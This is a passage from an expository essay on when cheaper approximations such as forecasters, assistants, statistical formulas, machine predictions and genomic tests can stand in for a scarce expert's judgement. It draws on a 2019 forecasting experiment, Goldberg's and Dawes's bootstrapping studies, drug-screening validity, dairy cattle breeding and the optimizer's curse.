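That figure is probably too optimistic. On most questions, the first person to predict was one of the best participants, and an organisation can't count on that. Later forecasters may also have stayed close to the combined forecast they could see, which would make their own knowledge look less useful than it was. Still, repeating the experiment with three or four forecasters per question seems a better next step than recruiting 19 again.

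The cost estimate left out the time the team spent designing and organising the experiment. Counting it would lower the ratio, perhaps by a lot, though a larger scheme could spread the design work over many more questions. The value estimate left out the time that the forecasters' research saved Van Nostrand. She reported informally that it had saved her between 0 and 60 minutes per question, but she hadn't kept the notes needed to work out an average.

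*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes the project as an exploration rather than a rigorous experiment. The team added the crowdworkers late, and it doubled the forecasters' payments after seeing the results because the scoring had proved too harsh. The experiment was meant to test whether forecasters could predict Van Nostrand's verdicts competently at all, and the team only later realised that the work might have been reasonably cost-effective. The 86% was calculated from one expert's eight verdicts on one book, and the experiment was not designed to support that calculation.

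### Two earlier trials that went badly

Before the main experiment, the team ran two smaller trials with about a tenth of the forecasting effort. The combined forecast predicted Van Nostrand's verdicts poorly in both. The reduced effort may be one reason, but her write-ups of what appear to be these trials suggest that the questions were also a problem.

*Epistemic spot check the fate of Rome Kyle Harper* (2019) deliberately included some vague questions to test how much ambiguity the method could tolerate, and concluded that it could tolerate less than these questions contained. One question asked whether the disease burden in Roman cities was "very high" even in good times. The expert expected to settle it in two minutes, but she couldn't tell where "high" ended and "very high" began, or whether diseases of malnutrition counted, and gave a range of 60% to 90%. Even a forecaster who knew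 everything about Roman disease would have had to guess how she would read the question.

She also misread one claim at least twice. According to the book, the Roman population grew mainly because fertility was high, not because mortality fell. But she asked whether a falling death rate was the cause when the population was growing, and she noticed the difference only when she wrote up the results. Forecasters who predicted her answer correctly would have been answering a different question from the one the book raised.

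In *Epistemic spot checks the fall of Rome* (2019), she reported giving the answers she thought she would reach after ten hours of work, though she spent 10 to 45 minutes on each question. So the forecasters were predicting her quick estimate of what she would conclude after longer research. The main experiment kept this arrangement, with about 45 minutes of research per claim.

### Would hiring researchers work as well?

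The reader who compared the method with ordinary employment argued that an employer can reward a researcher for a clear explanation, for choosing a neglected question, or for good work on a topic the employer never investigates. The forecasting scheme pays only for matching the expert on the claims she happens to judge. The scheme would make most sense if the expert couldn't assess other people's research fairly, but assessing research is usually much easier than doing it.

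The reader also asked what knowledge could earn forecasters money. A forecaster who uses evidence that the expert will never find may move the forecast away from the expert's verdict and lose part of the bonus. Evidence that everyone already has gives nobody an advantage. The incentives work properly only for evidence that other forecasters lack but that the expert would find in her own research.

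The team member who replied largely accepted this. Questions have to be hard enough for outside forecasters to be useful but open enough for them to make progress. He added that the scheme is less flexible than employing people and would probably be fairly expensive at first. He hoped the accuracy statistics would make a standardised process easier to improve. A simple way to reward explanations would be to pay people for comments that important forecasters rate highly.

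The experiment can't settle the dispute because nobody hired researchers to investigate the same ten claims, but its figures show how good they would have to be. A researcher who costs as much per claim as Van Nostrand would match the forecasters' return with a relative value of 72%. One who costs half as much would need only 36%. Neither standard seems demanding for a competent junior researcher with 45 minutes and a clear question. Forecasting looks more promising if it becomes much cheaper, for example by using fewer people per question.

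### A test of accuracy, with little extra coverage

Van Nostrand judged eight claims, and the forecasters added only two more. If each of her verdicts is worth 1, the two extra forecasts add 2 × 0.86 = 1.7 to her 8. But forecasting all ten claims cost as much as 12 of her verdicts. Most of that money paid for forecasts on claims she also judged, which measured the forecasters' accuracy but added little other value.

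A larger scheme would do much better in theory. With 100 claims and the same eight verdicts, forecasts on the other 92 would be worth 79 of her verdicts and cost as much as 120. Their return would be 66% of the return on her verdicts, compared with 14% in the ten-claim version. By the extension rule, one more forecast is worth paying for if one of her verdicts does at least 1.4 times as much good as it costs.

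This calculation assumes that the relative value stays at 86% as the scheme grows, which nobody tested. Even if the rewards grew with the number of claims, forecasters might not spread their effort evenly. The team found that forecasters cared most about whether a question was interesting, then about the payout, and less about how useful the answer would be. A list of 100 claims probably contains more dull ones than a list of ten.

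The extra claims would also come from other books and subjects. One reader of the 2019 posts pointed out that someone can learn to predict an expert well in one field and fail in another, where the expert relies on different knowledge and habits of reasoning. The team member who answered thought that people usually know when a subject is unfamiliar, and so would give less confident forecasts. That would prevent some serious errors, but an appropriately uncertain forecast is still less useful than an accurate one.

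The experiment also took expert time beyond the judging. Van Nostrand found the claims herself and spent three minutes on each first estimate. At that rate, first estimates for 100 claims would take five hours, almost as long as the six hours she spent judging. A working scheme could drop the first estimates, but somebody would still have to find each claim and word it clearly, and the Roman trials suggest that careless wording causes problems. The team listed question-writing as a potentially very large overhead.

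### Machines as forecasters

Machine predictions could reduce the cost per case far more than using fewer forecasters could. Researchers at the University of Oxford and Ought, an organisation that looked for ways to use machine learning in deliberation, had tried machine prediction before the Foretold experiment. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains that machine learning needs many examples, but a single careful judgement may take five hours. The researchers therefore proposed collecting many quick judgements and a few slow ones, and training a program on both to predict the slow ones.

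*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) reports about 25,000 judgements, each given as a probability, that more than 800 people made on two tasks. In one, participants guessed which of two quantities was larger, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They answered after 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and then had another three minutes to think. In the other, they judged whether political statements were true, with up to eight minutes in all and access to a search engine.

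The researchers measured each program's average squared error in predicting the slow answers. For example, predicting 70% when the person answered 90% gives a squared error of 0.04. Their baseline was a program that always predicts 50%.

| Prediction method | Political statements | Comparing quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best program, trained with all the available slow answers | 0.123 | 0.098 |
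| Best program, trained with very few slow answers | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| Predict the correct answer with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |

The best program reduced the error by 29% when people compared quantities but by only 10% on political statements. When the researchers hid nearly all the slow answers from the programs, the reductions fell to 19% and 7%. Quick answers therefore made up for some of the missing slow ones, though the improvement on political statements was small to begin with.

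In the last row of the table, a program that had every correct answer and predicted that people would give it with certainty did much worse than one that always predicted 50%. People were often unsure or wrong, so a program has to reproduce their uncertainty and mistakes to agree with them.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their data had serious flaws. The slow answers improved on the quick ones less than they had hoped, and real differences between participants were hard to separate from noise. They also had fewer than 2,500 questions for each task, too few for a program to learn much from the wording. One of the two best programs ignored what the question said and who was answering it, and used only other people's answers to the same question. Such a program can't help with a case that nobody has looked at, which is where an expert with too little time needs help. A third task, which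 asked researchers how useful they found particular machine-learning papers, was much closer to Samantha's job, but it attracted too few volunteers to be useful.

Modern language models remove the last of these limits because they can read and rate a new paper without any human judgements of it. The studies that compared AI ratings with those of The Unjournal's human reviewers tested this ability. A model's agreement with a reviewer means little unless we know how closely two reviewers agree with each other.

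Suppose two reviewers' scores for the same papers have a correlation of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a simple model, each score is a view the reviewers share plus personal noise. Even a perfect prediction of the shared view would then have a correlation of only 0.6, the square root of 0.36, with either reviewer's scores. An AI model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with one reviewer's scores would track the shared view slightly better than a second human reviewer does. An AI model that matches the agreement between humans is therefore about as informative as one more reviewer, provided it has not already seen the published reviews.

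That comparison is right when any qualified reviewer would do. If an organisation trusts Samantha in particular, the approximation also has to predict her personal standards, and the better comparison is with how closely she would agree with herself if she judged the same papers again without her notes.

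## Which errors change the result

The break-even rules multiply an average gain per case by the number of cases, and that average can hide several kinds of error. The assistants might fail on the essays that matter most, copy the lecturer's own mistakes, or do worse on essays from a course they have never marked. Each of these changes the expected gain. The assistants might also be too strict in some years and too lenient in others, which leaves the expected gain unchanged but makes any one year's result much less certain.

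### A few cases can carry most of the value

In the venture-capital example from *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the crowd always predicts "no investment" and is right 99 times in 100. Suppose that investing in any of 99 start-ups would lose £1 million and investing in the hundredth would earn £200 million. The crowd's one mistake then costs about twice as much as its 99 correct answers save.

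*Value-weighted accuracy* counts each case according to its stakes, meaning the difference between the result of the right decision and the result of the wrong one:

value-weighted accuracy = stakes of the correctly decided cases / stakes of all the cases.

The stakes total £299 million, and the crowd decides £99 million of that correctly, so its value-weighted accuracy is 33%. A bolder crowd that recommended the winner and nine bad start-ups would be right only 91 times in 100, but its value-weighted accuracy would be 290/299, or 97%.

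Even this figure means little until we compare it with the default. An investor who turns everyone away unread also scores 33%, so the first crowd adds nothing. In general,

gain = total stakes × (the approximation's value-weighted accuracy − the default's).

For the bolder crowd, that comes to £191 million, which is the £200 million from the winner minus £9 million lost on the others.

The same problem can affect the essays. The yes-or-no formula gave every needed rewrite a benefit of 10. Suppose instead that five of the 50 flawed essays would each gain 64 from a rewrite, and the other 45 would gain 4. The average is still 10, and the assistants still catch 40 of the 50. If they catch four of the five worst essays and 36 of the others, they gain 210 over the whole pile of 1,000, as before. But if the 40 they catch are all minor cases, the rewrites bring only 160, the false alarms lose 190,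 and the assistants do 30 units of net harm. Their hit rate and the average benefit are the same either way. The difference is the covariance between the value of a case and the chance of getting it right:

benefit obtained per flawed essay = average benefit × hit rate + covariance.

The covariance is zero when the assistants catch serious and minor flaws equally often, and −4.8 when they miss all five of the worst.

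A random audit can miss this. If the venture capitalist checks ten of the 100 start-ups, the sample will leave out the valuable one nine times out of ten, and the crowd will appear to have a perfect record.

The 2019 team worried that the covariance would usually be negative, because the most important questions may be the hardest to delegate. Forecasters can estimate how much index funds would benefit future philanthropists, but they would struggle to say which new ideas could reliably improve the long-term future. One commenter wrote that a question is hard to delegate if, for example, it requires deep knowledge of the field, depends on intuitions that the expert can't easily explain, or takes a lot of discussion to establish what she is asking.

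The team's experiment couldn't test this worry. It weighted the claims by importance, but they all came from one book, and someone had already managed to turn them into questions with numerical answers. As a better test, another reader proposed repeating the experiment with questions ranging from trivial ones to the hardest that one person could research alone, to see how quickly the forecasts get worse. Having the expert rate each question's importance would also help, since difficulty does no special harm if the hard questions aren't the valuable ones. The covariance can also be positive, as with essays that have no argument at all, which are both the most worth rewriting and the easiest to spot.

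### Errors that go the same way

People often expect that with enough cases an approximation's errors will average out. That is true of errors that have nothing to do with one another. If the errors on different cases tend to go the same way, averaging removes the part that is peculiar to each case and leaves the part they share. When any two errors have a correlation of ρ, an average over n cases is as uncertain as an average over

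n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent cases. For 10,000 cases and a correlation of 0.05, that is 10,000/501, or about 20. A hundred cases are already worth 17 independent ones, and no number of cases can be worth more than 1/ρ, which is 20.

A correlation as small as 0.05 can come from quite large swings in the false-alarm rate. Suppose the assistants send back 20% of sound essays on average, but 11% in lenient years and 29% in harsh ones, depending on how they read that year's marking guide. The verdicts on any two sound essays from the same year then have a correlation of about 0.05. If each false alarm counts as a loss of 2, the assistants gain 190 on 1,000 essays in a lenient year and lose 150 in a harsh one. The average is a gain of 20, the same as if they sent back 20% every year. But with a steady rate, the number of false alarms would mostly stay within 25 of the expected 190, and no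 year would come close to a loss of 150.

Shared errors don't change the expected gain, because averages add up in the same way whether or not the errors are related. A department that plans to run the scheme for twenty years and can offset bad years against good ones needn't worry much about them. They matter more if one bad batch does damage that later good ones can't repair, as when a forum drives away its best contributors or an investment fund runs out of money.

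They also matter when a department has to decide after a single trial. A trial on 10,000 essays from the same year provides no more information about the long-run false-alarm rate than 20 sound essays from 20 different years would. This risk is probably greater with a single formula or AI model than with a group of assistants, whose differing habits partly cancel out.

The formula also applies to several people judging the same case. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality test, the MMPI. They rated 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics. A judge's *validity* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true values, here the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical psychologist had a validity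 of 0.28, and the average of all 29 ratings had one of 0.35. If the psychologists' errors had been independent, the average would have reached about 0.84.

The psychologists were never likely to be independent, because they all worked from the same incomplete information. Even the best possible weighting of the 11 scores reached only 0.46. But the gap between 0.35 and 0.84 suggests how little a crowd can add when its members make the same mistakes. Shared errors may also help explain why most of the benefit in the 2019 experiment came from the first two predictions on each question. If the forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.5, two forecasters would be equivalent to 1.3 independent ones, and all 19 to only 1.9.

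### What agreement reveals about the truth

If an approximation's scores correlate at 0.8 with the expert's, and the expert's scores correlate at 0.8 with the truth, the approximation's validity (its correlation with the truth) could be anything from 0.28 to 1.00.

Let a be the approximation's correlation with the expert and e the expert's validity. Then

the approximation's validity = a × e + c × √(1 − a²) × √(1 − e²).

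The first term is the accuracy that the approximation gets by following the expert. The second depends on where it departs from her. The coefficient c is the correlation between the part of the approximation's scores that the expert's scores can't predict and the part of the truth that they can't predict. When the expert's scores correlate at 0.8 with both the approximation's scores and the truth, the validity is 0.64 + 0.36c. If the departures from the expert are unrelated to the truth, c is 0 and the validity is 0.64. If they always correct her errors, c is 1 and the validity is 1. If they always add to her errors, c is −1 and the validity is 0.28.

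Both extremes can arise in ordinary marking. Suppose an essay's true merit depends only on its argument, but the lecturer gives argument a weight of 0.8 and polished prose, which is unrelated to the quality of the argument, a weight of 0.6. Her validity is then 0.8. One assistant judges only the argument, so his marks have a correlation of 0.8 with the lecturer's and 1.00 with true merit. Another weights argument at 0.28 and polish at 0.96, so her marks also have a correlation of 0.8 with the lecturer's, but only 0.28 with true merit. An audit that compares the assistants with the lecturer will rate them as equally good.

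When agreement is lower, the approximation's validity could even be negative. If both correlations are 0.5, it can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. It is certain to be positive only when the squares of the two correlations add up to more than 1.

A reader of the 2019 posts raised a related objection. Van Nostrand and the successful forecasters, who came mostly from the same circles, might have shared a consistent bias. For example, the reader suggested, they might all be too ready to reject conventional wisdom on certain topics. Even without trying to predict her, the forecasters would then have matched some of her verdicts by making the same mistakes. The crowdworkers, who didn't share the bias, would have looked worse than they were.

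The reader guessed that shared bias explained only a small part of the forecasters' apparent value. A team member replied that the method was meant to get closer to the truth than most alternatives, but would probably still be several steps away, since whole societies make the same mistakes. Nobody knows how large the effect was, because any bias the forecasters shared with Van Nostrand counted as accuracy in the team's calculation. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* mentions a plan to use questions with known answers in future, which would let the team measure shared bias.

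### Formulas that beat the expert they copy

An approximation can also be more accurate than the expert it imitates. Goldberg built a formula for each of the 29 psychologists by finding the weights on the 11 test scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. Psychologists call this bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name. The typical formula had a validity of 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist, and 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

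The reason is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, while a formula always gives it the same score. The formulas had a correlation of 0.77 with the psychologists' ratings. If the formulas' departures from those ratings had been unrelated to the diagnoses, the formulas' validity would have been 0.77 × 0.28 = 0.22. It was 0.31 because most of what the formulas left out was noise.

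The models also left out some of the psychologists' real insight. If they had removed only noise, their validity would have been 0.28/0.77 = 0.36. Goldberg derived an equation that separates the two effects. Perfect consistency raised validity by about 0.07, but losing the insight that a weighted sum couldn't express lowered it by 0.04 to 0.05, leaving a net gain of about 0.03.

Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) pooled 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. On average, the judges had a validity of 0.55 and the formulas that copied them 0.64. The version in *Psychological Bulletin* (2008) covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ slightly. The 0.64 probably overstates the formulas' validity, because it comes from the same cases that researchers used to fit them. For many of the laboratory tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth also had to assume that the judges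 had no insight beyond what a weighted sum could express.

The formulas' advantage seems to be smaller when the judge is an expert. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, examined 52 tasks, leaving out studies in which the judges could learn from feedback. The formulas did better in 42 of them, with an average gain in validity of 0.07. But the gain was 0.12 over novices and only 0.03 over experts, with a 95% confidence interval for experts from −0.07 to 0.10. An organisation with a trusted expert should probably expect a gain close to 0.03, and perhaps none.

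A formula may not have to copy the expert closely to achieve this. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared formulas that copied judges with formulas whose weights were random, except that each piece of information counted in the right direction. He also tested equal weights. The table shows the average validity of each method in five studies.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
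|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

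Random weights did better than the copies in three of the five studies, and equal weights did better than both in all five. A more recent paper on hiring, *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020), found that weights chosen at random but applied consistently beat expert judgement across three datasets with 847 people in total.

According to Dawes, experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, in which doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula using the coded features did predict survival.

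This limits how much a formula can extend a scarce expert. If a clerk or a computer can collect the relevant information, we can apply the formula to thousands of cases without the expert. If only the doctor can read the biopsy, the formula may improve her verdicts, but she still has to read every one. An essay-marking formula would likewise require somebody to judge whether the argument is sound, which is the scarce skill. Similarly, Karelaia and Hogarth found that formulas had a bigger advantage when judges received the information ready-made than when they had to work it out. The advantage was also bigger when the outcome was more predictable and the judges less consistent.

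One apparent exception shows how much data preparation matters. A researcher asked 43 bank loan officers to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios. The officers were right 74% of the time, while formulas that copied them were right 72% of the time. Goldberg later rescaled the ratios because some had extreme values. When he rebuilt the formulas, 72% of them beat the officer they copied. Dawes added that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, was right 80% of the time.

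A formula removes the expert's inconsistency but keeps her bias. If the lecturer who is impressed by polish always applies the same weights, a formula fitted to her marks will reproduce her preference exactly and have the same validity as her marks, 0.8. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that when judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a simulation of them will misuse it too. The 2019 team found Van Nostrand highly consistent, so its forecasters probably couldn't have gained much by removing inconsistency from her verdicts. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) recommends the method for complex situations where experts' judgements are unreliable but have some validity. If there are good historical data on the outcomes, it advises using those instead.

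A higher validity also doesn't guarantee a higher net gain. As Karelaia and Hogarth point out, a correlation treats errors in either direction as equally bad, whereas one missed start-up can cost more than many poor investments. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using another of Goldberg's formulas because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no psychologist who did better. He clearly thought this a poor reason. It is one if only total accuracy matters, but it would be a good one if the obvious errors were also the more harmful ones, which can't be determined from correlations alone.

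### Unfamiliar cases

Accuracy is always measured on a particular set of cases, and wider coverage eventually brings in cases of a different kind, on which accuracy may differ greatly. In Goldberg's data, the typical formula had a validity of 0.48 at one of the seven hospitals and clinics and 0.13 at another, even though the formulas copied the same psychologists and used the same 11 test scores.

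The test scores were nearly as informative at the second location, where a formula fitted directly to the diagnoses reached a validity of 0.55, compared with 0.65 at the first. But the psychologists' way of weighing the scores suited only the first group of patients, and their own validity fell from 0.43 to 0.20. Agreement between the formulas and the psychologists fell only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.78, so anyone who checked only agreement would have noticed little wrong.

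Part of the drop may come from how the diagnoses were made. Goldberg marks the second sample as uncontaminated but not the first, which probably means that some of those who diagnosed the first group had seen the test results. That would make any method based on the test look better. Among the three uncontaminated samples, the typical formula's validity ranged only from 0.13 to 0.25, and with 181 patients or fewer in each, chance could account for much of that variation. Whatever the cause, an organisation that had measured 0.48 in one place and expected it elsewhere would have expected far too much.

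The reader who doubted that people could predict an expert in a new field also guessed that some methods would cope better than others. Someone with an explicit account of how the expert reasons might notice when it no longer fits and become less confident, while someone who relies on intuition might not. That seems plausible for people. A formula is fully explicit, but it produces a score for every patient whether or not its weights suit the case, so a person has to notice when they don't.

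How much accuracy an approximation can lose and still help depends on its margin. The assistants send back 20% of the sound essays in the courses they know. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the students benefit until that rate reaches 42%. Suppose the department adds 1,000 essays from a new course, where flaws are just as common, and the assistants send back half of the sound ones because they don't know what good work looks like there. Even if they still catch 80% of the flawed essays, the new course produces a net loss of 75. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 2, the break-even rate is only 21%, so almost any drop in accuracy would turn the gain into a loss.

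New courses also tend to produce shared errors. An assistant who misunderstands a subject's conventions will make the same mistake on essay after essay, and the department can't predict this from error rates on familiar courses. It would have to give the lecturer a separate random sample from the new course to judge. It should also ask whether she knows the subject well enough, because both the experts and the formulas were less accurate at the second hospital.

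## Choosing the best case from a larger pool

The break-even rules don't apply when the department has a single prize to give, because only the top-scored essay matters. The department needs to know how good that essay really is, on average, compared with the default of drawing the winner by lot.

### What a bigger pool is worth

Suppose that the true merit of the essays follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It is convenient to measure merit in standard deviations above the average. An essay at 1 is then better than 84% of the pile, and one at 2 is better than 98%. If a reader's scores are on the same scale and her errors are also normal, then for any essay

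true merit = validity × score + remainder,

where the remainder is unrelated to the score and averages zero. With a validity of 0.5, for example, an essay that the reader scores at 2 has an expected merit of 1. The top-scored essay has the highest of N scores, so

expected merit of the top-scored case = validity × expected maximum of N standard normal numbers.

This is the *selection formula*. The expected maximum is 1.539 for 10 cases, 2.508 for 100, 3.241 for 1,000 and 3.852 for 10,000. The table shows these values multiplied by validity.

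| Validity | 10 cases | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases | Cases needed to reach 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the lecturer) | 1.39 | 2.26 | 2.92 | 3.47 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.93 | about 215 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.54 | about 2,200 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.16 | about 300,000 |

If the lecturer has a validity of 0.9 and reads 10 essays, her favourite has an expected merit of 1.39. If her assistants have a validity of 0.5, their favourite has a slightly lower expected merit when they read 100 essays and a higher one when they read 1,000. At 0.4, it is still slightly lower even with 1,000 essays. At 0.3, they would need more essays than a university would receive to match her.

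Under the replacement rule, an approximation that does a third as much good per case as the expert needs three times her coverage, but when only the winner counts, one with a third of her validity needs 30,000 times her coverage. Outstanding essays are so rare that each tenfold increase in the pile adds less to the expected maximum than the one before. At a validity of 0.5, going from 1,000 essays to 10,000 adds 0.31, about as much as raising validity to 0.6 with 1,000 essays. At a validity of 0.3, the bigger pile adds only 0.18, while an extra 0.1 of validity still adds 0.32.

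In another way, choosing a winner is more forgiving than deciding every case. Any positive validity beats drawing lots, and there is no false-alarm rate at which the assistants start to do harm, because the department gives the prize to somebody anyway. As long as errors stay normally distributed and validity doesn't fall, a bigger pile never lowers the expected merit of the winner, although the improvement may not cover the assistants' wages.

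### Letting the approximation shortlist

The department can use both the lecturer and the assistants without changing the lecturer's workload. The assistants can score all 1,000 essays and pass their top 10 to the lecturer, who reads those and picks the winner.

The assistants' top 10 essays have an average score of about 2.65, so with a validity of 0.5 their average merit is about 1.33. Their merit still varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.88, because the assistants' scores explain only a quarter of the variation. The lecturer's validity within this group is about 0.88 instead of 0.9, since similar essays are slightly harder to rank. If her errors are independent of the assistants', choosing the best of the ten adds 0.88 × 0.88 × 1.54, or about 1.2. The winner's expected merit is therefore about 2.5, compared with 1.39 for the lecturer alone, 1.62 for the assistants alone and 2.92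 if she could read all 1,000 essays herself.

Most of the difference comes from the order of work. Suppose the lecturer reads 10 essays at random, the assistants read the other 990, and the department picks the essay with the highest expected merit. The same people spend the same time, but the winner's merit averages only 1.7 to 1.8.

Shortlisting also makes weak approximations useful. Assistants with a validity of 0.3 would have to choose from about 300,000 essays to replace the lecturer, but if they shortlist 10 of 1,000 for her, the winner's expected merit is about 2.1. An organisation that rejects an approximation because it is clearly worse than the expert may overlook its best use, which is shortlisting cases for the expert.

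Overlapping errors have little effect on the quality of the winner here. Suppose the lecturer and the assistants are impressed by the same polished prose, but their validities are still 0.9 and 0.5. The shortlist then contains too many polished essays, but because nearly all ten are polished, polish has little effect on which one she prefers. In the normal model, the winner's expected merit stays between 2.5 and 2.65 however closely their errors match. But she will overrate the shortlist as a whole, and her verdicts on it can't serve as an audit sample because the ten weren't chosen at random.

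### A better test or more candidates

Drug companies face the same choice on a huge scale. Here the expert is a clinical trial, and the approximations are laboratory screens and animal models used to predict which molecules would succeed in one. Through the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and the cost of screening a library of molecules has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose almost a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

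To explain this, Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a model much like the one above. Each molecule has a screening score and a true clinical value, and the correlation between the two is the screen's validity. The company takes a molecule forward if its score passes a threshold. A molecule is a *positive*, a drug that would succeed, if its true value passes a separate threshold. A company that screens more molecules can set a stricter score threshold. If it screens 1,000 for each one it takes forward, it can take only the top thousandth. The model gives the share of chosen molecules that are positives.

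For much of the range Scannell and Bosley examined, raising validity by 0.1 increased the share of positives among the chosen molecules more than screening ten times as many molecules did. Suppose 1% of molecules are positives, the screen has a validity of 0.4, and the company takes the top thousandth. In this model, about 14% of the chosen molecules are positives. Screening ten times as many and taking the top ten-thousandth increases that to 21%, while raising validity to 0.5 instead increases it to 23%. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in the industry would consider a 0.1 difference in validity small or be unable to detect it, whereas anyone would call a tenfold increase in screening large.

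The result applies when positives are rare. The model's figures are for early research, where at most a tenth of candidates would succeed. Scannell and Bosley expect different numbers in late trials, where many candidates would succeed. If 30% of molecules are positives, even a screen with a validity of 0.4 picks mostly positives. But when positives are extremely rare, screening more molecules can help more than improving validity. If only one molecule in 100,000 is a positive and validity is 0.5, about 0.16% of the chosen molecules are positives. Screening ten times as many molecules raises that share to about 0.45%, while raising validity to 0.6 increases it to only 0.3%.

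Adding weak tests doesn't easily make up for low validity either. In another calculation, a tenth of the candidates are positives, and each test passes the top-scoring tenth.

| Tests in a row | Validity of each test | Candidates screened per positive found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 |

The single good test also leaves a higher share of positives among the survivors than the weak tests do. Each weak test rejects some positives that the others would have kept. A second test can lower the share of positives if it mostly repeats the first one's results and has little connection with clinical success. So having the lecturer read the assistants' shortlist helps because she is accurate, not simply because she gives a second opinion.

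The model shows that small falls in validity could have cancelled enormous gains in speed, but not that they did. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the best disease models fall out of use because they lead to good treatments, and researchers then move on to diseases with poorer models. They also point to the mid-twentieth century, when researchers tested few drugs but watched their effects directly in patients. Testing these hypotheses would require measurements of validity that hardly anyone has. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022) repeats that success is extremely sensitive to validity, and says companies neglect it partly because it is hard to measure before a project succeeds or fails. Managers can count the molecules screened every week, so they are constantly tempted to improve that number instead.

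### A less accurate test that arrives sooner

Dairy breeders made faster progress after replacing an accurate test with a less accurate one. They used to judge a bull by progeny testing, which meant waiting for his daughters to grow up and produce milk. A genomic prediction estimates the bull's breeding value from his DNA while he is still young. According to *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection*, a study of North American Holsteins, these predictions are less accurate than progeny tests, but they let breeders select more strictly and start the next generation sooner.

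Breeders calculate the effect with the breeder's equation:

genetic gain per year = selection intensity × accuracy × genetic standard deviation / generation interval.

Selection intensity is the average score of the chosen animals in standard deviations, so it corresponds to the expected maximum in the selection formula. Accuracy corresponds to validity in that formula. The genetic standard deviation converts the result into the trait's units, such as litres of milk. The generation interval is the average age of the parents when their offspring are born. If accuracy fell by a quarter while the interval halved, the yearly gain would rise by half.

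The United States released its first official genomic evaluations in January 2009. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* reports that within a few years most breedings used bulls that had only a genomic evaluation. In American Holsteins, the generation interval for the fathers of bulls fell from about seven years to about three in the first five years, according to *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits*. *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds* reports that the interval was below two and a half years by the ninth year. It also reports that genetic progress in the largest populations has doubled.

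The most useful figures come from *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019), which compared bulls of three breeds in France born before and after the change. The last column of the table, calculated from those figures, is the rise in yearly gain divided by the reduction in the interval.

| Breed | Yearly genetic gain, compared with before | Generation interval shorter by a factor of | Gain per generation, compared with before |
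|---|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 150% | 1.7 | about 88% |
| Normande | 171% | 1.9 | about 90% |
| Holstein | 133% | 2.0 | about 67% |

So each generation seems to have improved less than before, while yearly progress rose because generations came faster. Lower accuracy is an obvious explanation for the smaller gains, and stricter selection evidently didn't make up for it. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and breeders may have changed their goals in the meantime, so genomic prediction may not fully explain either change. The approximation's main advantage in these herds still appears to have been its speed, which the selection formula doesn't include. A less accurate reviewer who answers in a day could have a similar advantage over an expert who takes a year, if each answer lets the next round of work begin.

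Unlike awarding a single prize, repeated selection can also make later pools less varied, because the winners become the parents of the next pool and may be closely related. In the North American Holsteins, the average inbreeding coefficient rose from 0.12 in 2011, when the first offspring of genomically selected bulls were born, to 0.15 in 2016. A research funder that picked every year's projects by the same formula might likewise end up with applicants who all resemble past winners.

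### The winner's score is too high

The top-scored essay is usually worse than its score suggests, even if the reader overrates essays no more often than she underrates them. An essay gets the top score partly because it is good and partly because the reader happened to overrate it. The more essays there are, the more luck is likely to have raised the top score. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, credits them with the term and mentions its author's own 2007 paper, which covered much of the same ground.

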